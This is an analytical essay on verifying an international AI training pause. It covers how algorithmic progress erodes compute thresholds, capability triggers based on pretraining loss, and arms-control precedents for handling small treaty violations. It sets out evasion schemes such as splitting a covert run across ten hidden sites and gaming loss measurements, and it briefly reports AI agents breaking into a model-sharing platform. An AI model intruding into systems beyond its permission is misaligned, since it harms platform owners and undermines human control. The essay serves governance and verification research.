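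If gw is right, the long-run rate may not have changed much, but a threshold could still fail suddenly. Two years of threefold annual gains, applied at once, would cut the compute requirement ninefold within months. A smaller step may already have occurred. In backslashN's thread on the same forum, Vladimir Nesov guessed that new pretraining methods in 2026 gave about a threefold gain, enough to cut his estimate for a model like Claude Fable 5.0 from 3 × 10^26 FLOP to 10^26. At g = 3, each such step shortens the time a threshold stays valid by a year.

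### Gains that appear only at large scale

The switch from LSTMs to transformers shows how strongly some gains depend on scale. In the MIT experiments, an LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the advantage was about 77-fold at 2017 budgets and 352-fold at 2023 budgets. Training larger models was enough to increase the advantage, without any improvement to the transformer itself.

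This matters because the formula applies to a fixed ability, while researchers estimated *g* during years when training budgets grew about fourfold annually. Part of the measured gain came from using existing methods at a scale that suited them, which did not reduce the compute needed for abilities models already had.

Gundlach and colleagues find a total gain at the smallest scales of between 20-fold and just under 100-fold over the whole period, or 1.3-fold to 1.5-fold a year. If a hidden site's algorithms improved 1.5-fold a year, 10,000 chips would take over eight years to become sufficient, compared with 3.1 years at g = 3.

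However, a hidden site of that size could benefit from nearly all the methods that Gundlach and colleagues examined, because its 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP is about 2,700 times the budget they used to represent 2023. Scale would hold it back only if more recent methods need runs of 10^26 FLOP or more to be worthwhile. The study leaves out methods invented after 2023, and its own models had no more than 29 million parameters. Ho and colleagues had looked for the same effect of scale in their data and found it negligible, while *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* had too few suitable models to test for it.

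*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) describes an extreme case, in which A is the quality of the algorithms and T the training compute:

capability = min(A, T) × T

Suppose a leading developer has T = 100 and A = 25, which gives a capability of 2,500. Better algorithms could reduce the compute needed for that capability to 50 but no further, because 50 × 50 = 2,500. A hidden site with T = 40 could never reach that capability. If real methods behaved like this, a significance threshold would eventually stop falling. The paper uses the equation to illustrate a possibility and does not estimate where such a floor might lie.

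Davidson thinks scale distorts the companies' own figures only slightly, because the companies probably compare each new model with the previous year's methods. In his hypothetical example, a company trains with 10^25 FLOP one year and 3 × 10^25 the next, and the new methods appear to be about three times as efficient, but they would be 2.5 times as efficient at the first year's compute. Using 2.5 in the formula extends the 3.1 years to 3.7, which is too small a difference for an agreement to rely on.

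### Why a relative threshold lasts longer

Better methods help both the hidden site and its lawful rivals. The table assumes that both adopt threefold gains at the same time. It gives the size of each run as the compute that 2026 methods would need to get the same result.

| Years from now | Lawful developer, training with 10^27 FLOP | Hidden site, training with 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP | Developer's advantage |
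|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10^27 | 3.5 × 10^25 | 29-fold |
| 1 | 3 × 10^27 | 1.1 × 10^26 | 29-fold |
| 2 | 9 × 10^27 | 3.2 × 10^26 | 29-fold |
| 3 | 2.7 × 10^28 | 9.5 × 10^26 | 29-fold |

In a race, the hidden site is no closer to the lead after three years. If the lawful developer also increases its computing fivefold a year, its advantage exceeds 700-fold after two years. Yet by then the hidden site can match Nesov's estimate for Claude Fable 5.0, and a year later it has almost reached the level of a 10^27 run in 2026. Pilz, Heim and Brown, whose work Scher and Thiergart draw on, distinguish between these two effects of greater efficiency: more actors gain access to a given ability, and actors who already have large amounts of compute get better performance from it.

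A relative threshold could therefore be set as a share of lawful computing and stay the same for years, whereas an absolute threshold has to fall as methods improve. Lawful developers may find a new danger first and have time to prepare defences before smaller projects catch up, but a halt on their progress would remove that head start. The relative threshold also fails if the violator keeps a better method secret, since a 29-fold improvement would eliminate the whole advantage in the table.

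### Whether an agreement would slow the decline

If many gains need large runs, limits on compute should also slow the discovery of new methods, as Gundlach and colleagues suggest. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* raises the possibility that researchers have found methods suited to large runs because they expected runs to keep growing. A cap would give them reason to look for methods that work well on less compute, and those methods would be the most useful to a covert project.

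The formula for research speed that Tadepalli took from Greenblatt allows a rough estimate. At half speed, a gain that used to take one year takes two. The table starts from g = 3 and applies each change to the 10,000-chip site.

| Change in research | Speed | Gain per year | Years until the site is sufficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 3.0-fold | 3.1 |
| A company's capabilities research falls from 64 to 15 per cent of its compute | 52% | 1.8-fold | 5.9 |
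| The top 500 researchers stop, on the guess of a member of MIRI's governance team | 33% | 1.4-fold | 9.2 |
| AI doubles research labour | 146% | 5.0-fold | 2.1 |
| AI quadruples research labour | 214% | 10.5-fold | 1.4 |
| AI quadruples labour and compute falls to 15 per cent | 112% | 3.4-fold | 2.7 |

In the last row, AI researchers more than offset the compute cap. The twofold and fourfold figures match self-reported productivity gains that METR cited with strong cautions, so the rows show what would follow if those reports were accurate.

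AI systems can already improve training methods on very little hardware. In April, METR (2026) described a public contest to train a small language model to a set loss as quickly as possible on eight H100s, in which AI agents had received credit for four recent contributions. Muon, a training method that also came out of the contest, was used to train the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2. METR notes that the agents may have seen relevant ideas in their training data. In July, it added that an agent might solve textbook problems well and still contribute nothing to the highly tuned methods of leading companies. Even so, the contest used only half the number of H100s that MIRI's draft would let anyone keep without monitoring.

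### Lowering the limit and leaving a margin

An agreement could lower its limit each year by the expected gain in algorithmic efficiency, but the limit would become too high if algorithms improved faster than expected. With an expected threefold gain each year, a limit of 10^26 FLOP would fall to about 3.3 × 10^25 after one year and 1.1 × 10^25 after two. After three years, the limit would be 4.6 times too high if the actual annual gain were fivefold, and 37 times too high if it were tenfold.

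IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Anthropic described 10^26 FLOP as a starting point for regulation when it supported SB 53, a California AI safety law. Since June 2026, the company has recommended 10^25. Sam McCandlish said that the higher figure could miss capable models, and that reliance on it had left the Hugging Face incident, in which AI agents broke into a model-sharing platform, outside the rules. He expects the lower figure to bring more of Anthropic's own models under regulation. The tenfold cut offsets about two years of gains at g = 3, or one year at g = 10.

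Lowering the legal threshold does not help monitors find smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten use the term "enforcement breaking point" for the threshold at which a policy stops working. They expect chip tracking and the supervision of declared data centres to keep working fairly well as thresholds fall, though at greater cost. The search for hidden chips would fail first. Once the smallest militarily significant run is smaller than the largest run a violator can hide, lowering the threshold further restricts lawful developers without making the hidden project easier to detect.

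A safety margin buys time in advance. If the limit is M times below the level where danger begins, the margin lasts:

ln M ÷ ln g

A tenfold margin lasts 2.1 years at g = 3 and one year at g = 10. A thousandfold margin, the gap between MIRI's limit of 10^24 and an ability that needs 10^27, lasts 6.3 years at g = 3 and three years at g = 10. Algorithmic progress would use up even that margin during a halt intended to last for decades, unless the halt also slowed research.

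### The dispute over 16 chips

MIRI's draft would allow unmonitored clusters of no more than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. In an online discussion of the draft, a critic called this limit too low. The critic took the largest training run as 5 × 10^26 FLOP and assumed 50 per cent utilisation:

5 × 10^26 ÷ (0.5 × 16 × 10^15) = 6.25 × 10^10 seconds, or about 1,980 years

Runs of that size had not caused a catastrophe, so the critic thought it enough that a small cluster would need about 50 years to match one. Allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms, the critic arrived at a limit of about 64 H100s.

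MIRI replied that the two sides had started from different danger levels. Its draft bans runs above 10^24 FLOP, one five-hundredth of the critic's figure. MIRI also recommended counting 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the speed of each chip. On those assumptions, 16 H100s would reach the limit in two years and 64 in six months.

Both calculations are correct, but the critic's tenfold allowance is hard to defend. Spread over 50 years, it is a gain of less than 5 per cent a year, and one objection in the discussion was that algorithms had improved more than tenfold in the past 50 years. With 8-bit arithmetic, a 16-chip cluster can perform about 5 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, a thousandth of the critic's frontier run. At g = 3, algorithms would close that gap in a little over six years. At the 1.5-fold rate that Gundlach and colleagues' small-scale results suggest, they would close it in about 17.

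The critic's better argument is about memory capacity. Sixteen H100s have 1,280 gigabytes of memory in total, barely enough to store a model with a trillion weights at one byte each, and training needs several times as much. A violator could move data in and out of slower memory or design a smaller model, but the FLOP calculation ignores the delay from the first and the loss of quality from the second. For today's largest models, 64 chips may therefore be a tolerable limit. MIRI's lower limit makes more sense for an agreement that has to last for decades and cannot be relied on to stop research.

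### Using capabilities as a trigger

An agreement could measure models' capabilities and tighten its rules when those capabilities reach a set level. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a version of this, with common limits based partly on pretraining loss. As Kaplan describes the plan, companies would promise not to cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a METR staff member who was unsure that loss was the right measure but preferred it to compute alone, since efficiency gains account for much of the recent acceleration.

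Loss would reflect an improvement in pretraining methods even if it required no extra compute. It would not reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and a developer could manipulate it. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, imagine a very capable model that never writes the letter Z, so its measured loss on ordinary text would be infinite. Auditors would notice that trick, but a developer could find subtler ones, such as changing how the model divides text into tokens. Larsen and colleagues propose that auditors read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model briefly to bring out abilities its developer had concealed.

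According to 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI提议给AI设“限速牌”，Anthropic回应* (2026), Kaplan also objects that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that act against human intentions. He would also track overall ability after training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. Tracking the last would give negotiators warning that *g* might be about to rise.

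Monitors cannot test a model they have not found, so capability triggers cannot replace a compute threshold for hidden projects. But tests of lawful models can show when that threshold is too high. If a lawful model trained with 10^25 FLOP shows a dangerous ability in testing, a secret run of the same size must count as significant. This evidence arrives late, because the more efficient training method already exists by the time the model is tested. Monitors could get earlier notice by requiring developers to train small models with each new method and report how much compute it saves.

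### Restricting research and setting expiry dates

Limits on research address the cause of the decline, but they are hard to enforce because many useful experiments need little compute. Koopmanschap and Barten leave the effect of research bans for future work. The estimates of half speed and a third of normal speed in the table above rest on assumed exponents and one person's guess.

The case for trying to restrict new methods is strongest when an agreement limits training but lets unused methods accumulate. If algorithmic efficiency triples each year (g = 3), three years of unused methods would make training 27 times as efficient. Larsen and colleagues still support a limit on pretraining loss because a temporary delay is useful, but they would favour it much more if it also restricted this build-up.

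The AI Futures Project plans to publish new methods on the assumption that monitors supervise every cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN suggests that, after McCandlish's disclosure, unmonitored clusters may become dangerous much sooner than the project assumed. Another participant in the thread concluded that a pause could not last as long as the project had modelled.

An expiry date forces the parties to reconsider a number they might otherwise leave alone. New START had a term of ten years, during which the military effect of a warhead changed little. By contrast, in ten years at g = 3, the compute needed for a given ability would fall 59,000-fold. Daley wants joint technical work on AI monitoring to proceed in short cycles that the parties can revise, and they would need to revise the limits on a similar timetable.

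Governments can use the formula to estimate how short the review cycle should be. If g might be 10 and a 10,000-chip site might escape detection, a threshold based on an ability that needs 10^27 FLOP stays valid for about 18 months. If governments need six months to agree on a new figure and monitors need another six to prepare for it, the first review has to begin six months after the agreement starts.

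The default outcome if the parties fail to agree matters as much as the date. If the old limit lapses, a country that wants to resume training can refuse every revision and wait for the limit to expire. Under a different rule, the limit could fall tenfold automatically unless the parties vote to keep it. Any country that wanted the higher limit would then have to persuade the others, though a country that found the automatic cut too severe could still withdraw with any methods it had saved up.

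## What to do about violations below the threshold

Some violations will fall below a significance threshold however often governments revise it. The main objection to the criterion is that it seems to permit these violations. Several small breaches can add up to a large one. A government may also commit a small breach to test how others react, or because it never meant to comply.

In 1992, US Secretary of State James Baker accepted part of this objection at the ratification hearings on START I, a treaty that cut American and Soviet long-range nuclear weapons. He repeated Nitze's definition but added that monitors should also detect "patterns of marginal violations" that posed no immediate risk. The physicist David Hafemeister, then on the staff of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, records the addition in *Presidential Report to the Congress*.

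The Reagan administration had gone further. Reagan's 1985 *Message to the Congress Transmitting a Report on Soviet Noncompliance* demanded strict compliance with every provision. *Statement by Assistant to the President for Press Relations Fitzwater* called all violations significant because they undermine confidence if a country can choose which provisions to obey. For example, Soviet underground nuclear tests regularly leaked debris across the country's borders, which the United States considered a breach of the 1963 test-ban treaty. *Soviet Noncompliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Reagan, 1987) conceded that the leaks had no apparent military significance. But Soviet officials refused to discuss them, and Reagan took the refusal as a reason to doubt their sincerity about arms control in general.

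Paula DeSutter, a former head of treaty verification at the State Department, suggested a way to tell mistakes from tests of resolve (House Armed Services Committee, *INF Withdrawal and the Future of Arms Control*, 2019). A government that has made a mistake usually corrects it once another party raises it, she testified, so a refusal to correct it suggests the breach was deliberate. She added that other countries watch what happens to a violator, and that every limit weakens if nobody responds.

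### The cost of punishing every breach

The Soviet Union broke the INF Treaty repeatedly in its first years. It moved missiles on their launchers in a way the treaty did not allow, and for ten days in 1990 it refused to let Americans X-ray missiles leaving a factory. Hafemeister attributes most of these breaches to sloppiness and disagreements over procedure, and the two sides settled many of them by talking. The Soviet Union also destroyed 1,846 missiles, which could have carried 3,154 warheads. If Washington had left the treaty over the procedural breaches, it would have put the destruction of these missiles at risk, which mattered much more.

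The accuser can also be wrong, and an automatic penalty would then punish a country for the accuser's error. In 1987 American agencies split three to three on whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded a 150-kiloton limit, and Reagan decided that a violation was "likely". His successor withdrew the charge in 1990, after measurements at the Soviet test site and better corrections for its geology.

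Honest mistakes would be common under an AI agreement. If it covered 1,000 data centres and each had a 5 per cent chance of misreporting something in a given year, monitors would face about 50 breaches, or roughly one a week. An agreement that treated every breach as grounds for withdrawal would soon collapse. Governments can still record and query each one without threatening to leave over it.

### The Krasnoyarsk radar

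The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 barred the United States and the Soviet Union from defending their whole territory against missiles. Each could build early-warning radars only on the edge of its territory, facing outward, because a large radar in the interior might also guide interceptors. By August 1983, American satellites had photographed a large radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, deep in Siberia. It had gone undetected for about 18 months because American intelligence did not know to look for it, according to *The Verification Issue* (Dewey 1987), a report for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank.

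Hafemeister calls the radar a clear-cut violation but not a militarily significant one, because it would have done little to help shoot down American missiles. The Federation of American Scientists argued similarly in 1984 that the United States had 5,000 warheads on submarines, and that one huge, vulnerable radar was not a missile defence.

The Heritage Foundation's *Soviet SALT Cheating* (1983) disagreed. It warned that the radar closed a gap in Soviet coverage and, together with existing radars, would soon help the Soviet Union mount a formidable defence against American retaliation. The foundation urged Washington to abandon the treaty unless Moscow could refute the evidence. Four years later, Dewey listed the radar among the most serious of the militarily significant Soviet violations.

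Hafemeister judged the radar by itself, while the Heritage analysts judged the defence it might become part of. Large radars take years to build, so the ban on them gave each side warning that the other was preparing a nationwide defence. If the radars take six years and the rest of the system takes one, a country that has finished its radars has cut the warning time from six years to one, although it still cannot shoot down a missile. For this reason, Reagan's 1987 report stressed the "totality" of Soviet work on missile defence, including components that crews could deploy in months.

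Later evidence favours Hafemeister. Michael Krepon, in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019), cites a book by two former Soviet arms-control experts who said the site was chosen to save money. A legal site in the far north would have meant building in brutal weather with no infrastructure. In an internal note from December 1986, which George Washington University has published, Soviet officials conceded that the radar broke the treaty because it faced inward to cover missiles coming from the north-east. That fits an early-warning radar in an illegal place. The critics were right that the Soviet Union had knowingly broken the treaty, but the breach was weak evidence of its intentions.

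US officials had to decide how to respond without knowing this. In July 1988, a staff paper for Reagan, attached to *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Powell)*, discussed whether to declare a "material breach", which would give the United States the right to suspend the treaty. Opponents warned that declaring a breach and then doing nothing might signal weakness, and no agency had proposed suspending any part of the treaty. Both options in the paper instead ruled out a START treaty until the Soviet Union resolved the violation.

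Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet leader, wanted that treaty. In September 1989 his foreign minister admitted what the radar was and promised to dismantle it. Washington had withheld something the Soviet Union valued while keeping the ABM Treaty in force. But this came six years after the radar was discovered, and the same approach would be far too slow against a 100-day training run.

### The missile that ended the INF Treaty

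Russia's breach of the INF Treaty ended differently. The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* gives the American account. Russia tested a cruise missile, the 9M729, from a fixed launcher at ranges well over 500 kilometres, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and then tested it from a mobile ground launcher at shorter ranges. Together, the tests gave Russia a ground-launched missile of the kind the treaty banned. Russia denied that the missile had the longer range, but apparently began deploying it in December 2016.

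American officials described the missile's military effect differently. James Mattis, the incoming Secretary of Defense, told the Senate in early 2017 that it would not give Russia a "significant military advantage", though it increased the risk to American allies. In March General Paul Selva, the second-ranking American officer, said that Russia had deployed the missile to threaten NATO. According to RFE/RL, he told Congress that it put most American facilities in Europe at risk. In *Prepared Statement*, Wolfsthal (2017), a former Obama administration official, doubted that a limited number of the missiles was strategically significant but had no doubt about the political significance.

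These statements are compatible because Russia also had cruise missiles on ships and aircraft, which the treaty did not cover. A new missile could therefore endanger a base without greatly changing the balance. Alexander Vershbow, a former deputy head of NATO, told the 2019 House hearing that the United States could adapt existing weapons programmes to cancel out the advantage Russia hoped to gain.

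However, a violation can also be significant because it defeats an agreement's purpose. The INF Treaty existed to eliminate a whole class of missiles, and Congress declared in 2018 that Russia had defeated the treaty's object and purpose. By that test, the deployment was significant even if Mattis was right about the military balance.

President Trump announced in October 2018 that the United States would withdraw, citing the Russian breach and China's freedom to build such missiles. The treaty lapsed on 2 August 2019. Former senator Richard Lugar told the House hearing that Russian violations were easier to expose and reverse inside the treaty than outside it. DeSutter replied that America could not keep complying alone after years of failed diplomacy.

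Lugar's argument is strongest when both parties still value the agreement. The Soviet Union gave up the radar because it wanted START. Russia, by contrast, had complained for years that the INF Treaty put it at a disadvantage, and the United States had begun to want similar missiles to counter China's. Both governments saw less to lose, so a better response to the breach might have delayed the treaty's end but might not have prevented it.

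### From finding a breach to acting on it

Fred Iklé, an American strategist who later headed the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, examined this problem in a 1961 article, "After Detection—What?" Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, summarises Iklé as arguing that detection deters a violator only if the violator expects the response to leave it worse off. A violator may hope to discourage, evade or absorb the response. Iklé also thought that people around the world would soon forget a violation, and that the injured country might not want to put its other policies at risk by responding.

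Iklé distinguished responses that restore the earlier military situation from those that punish. If the injured country only restores the balance, the cheat gains if undetected and loses nothing if caught. The penalty in the deterrence formula given earlier is then zero, so even a 99 per cent chance of detection would not deter a government that cared only about gains and losses. Punishment also burdens the injured country with what Iklé called a "double sacrifice", meaning higher military spending and the risk of a faster arms race.

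Governments often hesitate to pay for a response. In late 1985, while the Reagan administration was considering new weapons programmes in response to Soviet violations, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff refused to support any that would take money from existing plans. *Memorandum From the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff (Crowe)* (1985) cites the budget cuts then before Congress.

In the INF case, the United States noticed worrying Russian activity as early as 2008 but did not raise it with Moscow until 2013 or accuse Russia publicly until 2014. The treaty's commission for disputes did not meet until November 2016, its first meeting in 13 years, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Cites Russia for Banned Missile*. Vershbow said the allies accepted unequivocal language about the violation only after Washington showed them more sensitive evidence.

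Small violations lengthen the delay because few countries feel threatened by them. Roberts observes that Middle Eastern states showed little interest in North Korea's nuclear violations, and that East Asian states showed little interest in Iraq's. If many countries joined an AI agreement, most would have little reason to quarrel with a major power over 2,000 missing chips.

### When ten small sites make one large violation

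Suppose an agreement caps training at 10^25 FLOP and its members treat 10,000 undeclared H100-equivalents as a significant violation. A government sets up ten secret sites with 2,000 H100-equivalents each. At 40 per cent utilisation, one site can perform 6.9 × 10^24 FLOP in 100 days, which is below the cap. If all ten sites train a single model together, they can perform 6.9 × 10^25 FLOP. Even if slow connections between the sites halved utilisation, the total would be 3.5 times the cap. That would be enough for a nine-month lead over lawful developers if older models were gone.

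Each site is also far too small for monitors to find reliably. If they have an independent 10 per cent chance of finding each one, they have a 65 per cent chance of finding at least one but only about a 0.2 per cent chance of finding the five needed to reach the threshold. If they find anything, it will therefore most likely be a single site, which looks like a minor breach.

That discovery is still evidence of a larger scheme. Monitors would find exactly one site 39 per cent of the time if there were ten, and 10 per cent if there were only one. If they had previously thought ten sites a tenth as likely as one, the probability of ten would rise from 9 to 28 per cent. That is too low to justify an accusation but high enough to justify searching for more sites.

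The members also need a rule for adding up violations across sites. Daley asks how monitors should aggregate a run distributed across sites but does not propose a method. The members could add up violations that share an owner, a period or a purpose.

| Monitors add up | What this catches | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| All undeclared chips under one owner's control, including rented chips and front companies | One company or ministry with many small sites | A project divided among several owners |
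| All undeclared computing over a rolling period, such as two years | A small site that runs for a long time, or repeated short runs | A project that starts before the period or outlasts it |
| All sites that contribute to the same model or share code, data or staff | A project spread across owners and countries | Links that monitors cannot see |

If three companies owned four, three and three of the ten sites, their totals would be 8,000, 6,000 and 6,000 H100-equivalents. Each total is below the threshold, so only a rule that groups sites by purpose would count them together as a violation of 20,000. But purpose is the hardest of the three grouping criteria to prove, because monitors may need to examine the code at each site. The agreement could shift the burden of proof by treating all unexplained sites in one country as a single project until the government shows that they are separate.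 This would give governments a reason to police their own companies, though they would sometimes be blamed for unrelated private cheating.

The period should be rolling. If the limit reset each January, a 100-day run beginning in mid-November would count half towards each year. A long period also has the drawback that honest errors add up. A country that made an error of 500 chips every three months would reach 10,000 in five years. Using DeSutter's distinction, monitors could stop counting an error once the country had corrected it.

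Some preparations involve no computing. In the covert project described earlier, the government spent 12 months fitting out its site and finished the model in month 21. If it had secretly prepared an empty building with power and cooling in advance, monitors would have counted no chips there, but the project would have needed only nine more months. As with the Krasnoyarsk radar, it would be better to measure such a breach by how much warning time it removes.

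### Graduated responses

A graduated response begins with a step that does little harm if the suspicion is wrong. The later steps in the table follow Daley's suggestions. The deadlines are examples for a run of about 100 days.

| What monitors know | Response | Deadline | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unexplained discrepancy | Private questions through a joint commission | 7 days | A credible explanation and a corrected declaration |
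| No adequate answer, or a repeated breach | Inspection at short notice and a search for linked sites | 7 more days | Inspectors account for the chips |
| A refused inspection, or several linked breaches | Suspension of chip deliveries, cloud services or market access | Immediate | Inspectors confirm that the violator has corrected the breach |

If the violation exceeded the threshold in total, governments would use the responses to large breaches discussed earlier. Monitors who raised their first question on day 30 of a training run would reach the third step by day 44, with 56 days of training left. The schedule has to be this fast even for apparently small breaches because monitors may have found only one of ten sites.

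Wolfsthal took a similar approach to the INF dispute. He wanted to publish more of the evidence, impose sanctions on companies linked to the missile and, until Russia complied, restrict its rights under the Open Skies Treaty, which allowed observation flights. He would have left New START alone because it still served American security. An AI agreement could likewise suspend commercial benefits while continuing the inspections and notices that protect everyone.

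It is hard to make a penalty both proportionate and large enough to deter. If monitors have a 10 per cent chance of finding a site with 2,000 chips, the penalty must exceed nine times the gain to deter a violation, which is equivalent to withholding more than 18,000 chips. Governments might consider that excessive for one small site. They could start with a smaller penalty and raise it for repeated or linked breaches, though this would not deter every minor violation.

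### How opponents can use the threshold

Daley describes adequate verification as a political settlement because governments have to choose how much undetected cheating to accept. He warns that opponents of an agreement can present any hypothetical evasion as proof that the agreement can't be verified. The 1997 demand that monitors detect a single ton of chemical agent would have let opponents do this.

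The ten-site scheme could become such an argument. If monitors learned to find sites with 2,000 chips, an opponent could suggest 100 sites with 200 each. Supporters could reply by estimating how much more likely the new scheme would be to leak. With ten people per site, the number of insiders would rise from 100 to 1,000. If each had a 1 per cent chance of talking in a year, as in the earlier illustration, the chance of a leak would rise from 63 per cent to more than 99 per cent. The opponent could fairly dispute the 1 per cent, but the argument would then be about something researchers can study.

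Daley expects each demand for certainty to lead to another. Closer inspection exposes more secrets, so the inspected country restricts access. That leaves more doubt, which opponents use to demand still closer inspection. He recommends testing evasions under assumptions the parties agree on beforehand, with disclosed funding and independent replication. A panel that both sides trusted could handle the sensitive tests and publish its conclusions without explaining how to cheat. Anyone demanding more access would then need tested evidence, though Daley doubts any procedure can remove the politics.

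### Whether to publish the threshold

A published threshold makes it easier to treat countries consistently. A government could not dismiss 8,000 hidden chips as trivial in an ally's case and then call the same number intolerable in a rival's. It would also be harder for the government's domestic opponents to raise the standard after each success, and for its leaders to overlook a serious breach when responding was inconvenient.

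A cheat that knows the threshold is 10,000 chips can hide 9,900 and expect a mild response. If it knows only that the threshold is between 5,000 and 15,000, with every value equally likely, hiding 9,900 carries a 49 per cent chance of crossing it. To keep that chance to 10 per cent, the cheat must hide no more than 6,000.

This advantage exists only if each government sets its own figure. If the parties negotiate the threshold, as Daley proposes, they all know it, even if they keep it from the public. A private figure is also easy to change under political pressure. By October 2018, Mattis was calling the INF violation "untenable". Russia had deployed more missiles by then, but without a figure set beforehand, nobody outside the government could tell whether the threat had grown or the standard had changed.

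The parties could publish the legal limit, the rules for adding up breaches and the first steps of the response. Each government could keep private how large a violation would make it resume training or withdraw, but give that figure in advance to a legislative committee, which would see any later change. A party that cheated would know that every breach it was caught in would bring questions and perhaps an inspection, but it would not know how much it could hide before the others abandoned the agreement.
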